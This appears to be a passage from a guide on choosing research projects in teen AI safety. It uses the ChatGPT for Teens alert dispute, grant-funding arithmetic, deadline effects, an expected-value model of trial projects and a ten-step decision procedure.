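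A dispute about ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026, shows how to tell which work others will do and which they won't. Its parental alerts are meant to warn parents when a teenager may be in danger. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough.

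A new team could probably settle this in a few weeks by recording when each pair of accounts was linked, then sending the same messages after one day, one week and one month. But the Institute already has accounts, staff and an obvious reason to repeat the test, and OpenAI can check its own logs, so a newcomer would contribute little. Both are less likely to study whether an alert helps the teenager. Some parents will respond calmly and find a doctor. Others will take away the phone or get angry, and their child may stop confiding in anyone. Studying this requires families who have received an alert, and the findings would be useful to every company that builds such a system.

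Governments may also require companies to do some of the work. European policymakers are developing an EU Kids Act. If it requires risk assessments, companies will have to pay for routine safety tests. Independent researchers could then do more good by checking whether those tests measure anything that matters.

New funders also change the calculation. If all of OpenAI's $5 million went to the emotional-support question within one year, and the $10 million estimate didn't already include it, R would rise to $15 million and the value of the next dollar would fall by a third. The actual fall should be smaller, because the grants also cover friendships, family life and much else. Young Futures is putting $15 million over three years into Groundwork. That money should hardly count towards R, because the initiative mainly supports charities working with young people in the United States and Britain,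 not research.

The conditions on a grant show which work is still missing. OpenAI judged proposals partly on how well they complemented its internal research, and said it might prefer studies involving ChatGPT. It encouraged researchers to publish but did not require them to. It also judged whether a project could produce trustworthy findings even if they were bad for AI companies, so it did not exclude critical work. Independent money still looks better spent on comparing several companies' chatbots, with a public commitment to release the results whatever they are, than on another study of ChatGPT alone.

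### How extra money changes other people's spending

A field can be short of money without being short of researchers. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 entries that OpenAI called high-quality. If the average grant was $50,000, which is a guess, at most 40 entries, or 4%, could win.

Another $1 million would therefore probably pay for decent projects that would otherwise not happen, which is good news for a funder. A researcher who wins a grant, however, takes it from the next applicant, so they contribute only the difference in quality between the two projects. A researcher who brings something the others lack, such as families who have consented to take part, adds more than one who writes a slightly better proposal for the same kind of test.

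The formula assumes that other funders won't react, which Cotton-Barratt expects to be roughly right in the very short term. Over a few years, early work may attract funders by showing that progress is possible. In the long run, it may deter them because the best opportunities will be gone.

If an extra dollar attracts another 50 cents, the field gets $1.50 of work. If it instead displaces 50 cents from other funders, the field gains only 50 cents. But if those funders spend the displaced money on something 80% as useful, the total benefit is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 of the original estimate. Displacement therefore reduces the benefit only slightly when the other funders have good alternatives, and a lot when they would spend the money on something useless.

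The record from 2026 suggests attraction but doesn't prove it. In July, two months after the Youth AI Safety Institute opened, Harvard announced a research programme in collaboration with it (Berkman Klein Center, *Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety*, 2026). However, the centre's director had already praised the Institute in Common Sense Media's launch announcement, so the two may have planned to work together from the start. OpenAI's case is similarly unclear. After receiving a large number of applications for its mental health grants, it said it was looking for ways to expand the programme, and a little over seven months later it announced the larger fund for research on teenagers. But it was also facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, which may have mattered more.

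### Deadlines set by laws and launches

A study that is finished after the decision it was meant to inform may be worth very little. If legislators will settle the text of a law in 12 months, a nine-month study can still change it, but an 18-month study would be too late for anything except the guidance regulators might write afterward. A smaller study that finishes in time can be more useful than a better one that finishes late, so researchers should find out which decision comes next before they choose a method.

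Product launches create a different kind of deadline. The Youth AI Safety Institute had already run full tests on ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, so it could repeat the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the teen mode launched. A team that began work on August 19 could not have made that comparison. The Institute used more than 4,000 prompts in all. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made, and some protections had got worse.

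A weakness of this design is that OpenAI might have changed the underlying model in the same weeks, and researchers could mistake the effects of that change for effects of the teen mode. Running the same prompts on adult accounts before and after the launch would help separate the two. A team that wants to study the next launch should have its prompts, accounts and control group ready beforehand. OpenAI has said it wants to add flashcards, easier quizzes and a tool for planning college applications, so a researcher interested in learning could take baseline measurements now.

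OpenAI's call for research on teenagers was open for four weeks and closed on October 6, 2026. That is enough time to write a three-page application, but not to get a school and an ethics board to agree to a study. The people best placed to apply already had both agreements, so a newcomer should probably approach schools and ethics boards before the next call appears.

Funders can wait more easily than researchers, but their money does less good if they wait while spending in the field is growing. At 3% interest, $1 million grows to $1.03 million in a year. If yearly spending on the question rises from $10 million to $15 million over the same year, the $1.03 million will do about 30% less good than $1 million would have done at the start. Waiting makes sense mainly if the funder expects to learn something important in the meantime, such as the share of teenagers harmed.

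### What AI will make cheap

Language models can already write test prompts, translate them, play a teenager, run thousands of conversations and produce a first set of grades. These jobs will keep getting cheaper. If a project consists entirely of them, someone else can do it next month for less money, and the company whose product it tests can do it internally.

Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours: 700 for prompts, code and analysis, and 300 for interviews with teenagers. If AI cuts the 700 hours to 70, the project takes 370 hours, and interviews make up 81% of them. A researcher planning for the next two years should therefore learn the skills needed for the interviews.

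AI still can't supply evidence about how real teenagers behave. In its guidance to grant applicants, Anthropic calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and asks researchers to check them against real use where possible. It also asks researchers to compare AI graders with human experts, report the level of agreement, and have people read a sample of the conversations. Each check needs something a model can't provide, such as a psychologist's time or records of what teenagers typed.

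Data agreements are probably the hardest of these to copy. Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 using a tool that protected users' privacy. The groups chose their own questions. Under the contract, Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse its products. The contract is a useful model for a similar agreement covering teenagers' conversations, which would need stronger protections.

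Other companies may be less willing. In a call for economic research, OpenAI ruled out sharing conversation data with outside researchers "under any circumstances", though it was open to other uses of approved data. Someone planning to study teenagers' chats with ChatGPT will probably have to collect them from the teenagers, or ask OpenAI to run an analysis without handing over the conversations.

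### A short trial before committing

Many of these unknowns are cheaper to test than to argue about. Suppose a researcher has 24 months and a safe project that produces 1 unit of value per month, or 24 units in total. They could instead spend the first three months trying out a riskier project. There is a 20% chance that the trial will reveal work worth 5 units per month. Otherwise they return to the safe project for the remaining 21 months. The expected value of starting with the trial is

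21 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5) = 37.8 units.

The trial is worth running even though it fails four times out of five. It breaks even when the chance of success is about 3.6%, because 21 × (1 + 4 × 0.036) is about 24.

This calculation assumes that the trial itself produces nothing of value, that it always gives the right answer, that the researcher can switch at once, and that the safe project is still available afterwards. The table relaxes some of these assumptions and changes some of the numbers.

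| Change to the example | Starting with the trial | Safe project only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 24 |
| The trial misses half of the good opportunities | 29.4 | 24 |
| The better project takes six unproductive months to learn | 31.8 | 24 |
| The better project is worth only 1.5 units per month | 23.1 | 24 |
| The researcher has only 6 months in total | 5.4 | 6 |

Trials are worthwhile when the possible gain is large and there is plenty of time left to use it. A student with one summer should usually pick a question that is likely to work out and finish it. A student starting a doctorate, or a researcher thinking of changing fields, has much more to gain from a trial.

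A good trial tests whatever is most likely to make the project fail. For a study of whether parental alerts help teenagers, that is probably recruitment, which reading another 50 papers during those three months wouldn't test. The researcher might instead ask a school to contact 50 families. If 25 agree to take part, a full study is realistic, but if only 5 do, a study that needs 800 families would have to approach about 8,000.

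Before the trial, the researcher should write down which result would end the project, because people who have spent three months on an idea tend to find reasons to continue.

### A decision procedure

A researcher can use the procedure below to move from a vague interest to a commitment. "Stop" means dropping this project, though a neighbouring question may still be worth the effort.

| Step | What to do | Stop if |
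|---|---|---|
| 1. Define | Write down the question, who is harmed, what counts as solved and what the next unit of work is | You can't describe a first study or how you would measure success |
| 2. Count | Search under other names and in other disciplines, then ask insiders about unpublished work | Someone has answered the question well, or will before you finish, and a repeat would add little |
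| 3. Estimate | Give the harm, spending and chance of success a low, middle and high value, and label the guesses | The project is worse than your best alternative even with the favourable values |
| 4. Vary | Change one input at a time | One uncertain input decides the answer and you could study it first; do that instead |
| 5. Compare | Run the break-even test against a well-studied area, counting company work on both sides | The other area clears the threshold easily on the values you hold, and you would be about as productive there |
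| 6. Check access | List the permissions, participants, clinicians and data you need | The work would be illegal without authorisation you can't get, or nobody on the team could respond to a child in danger |
| 7. Check the counterfactual | Ask companies, regulators and funders what they plan to do, and consider what AI will soon do cheaply | Others would do nearly the same work at nearly the same time |
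| 8. Check the date | Find the law, launch or funding decision that the result could influence | The result would come too late and have no other use |
| 9. Try it | Spend about an eighth of your time on the part most likely to fail | The trial gives the result that you wrote down in advance as a reason to quit |
| 10. Commit | Start the full project and set a date to repeat steps 2, 7 and 8 | New work has since answered the question, or the people who would have used the answer no longer need it |
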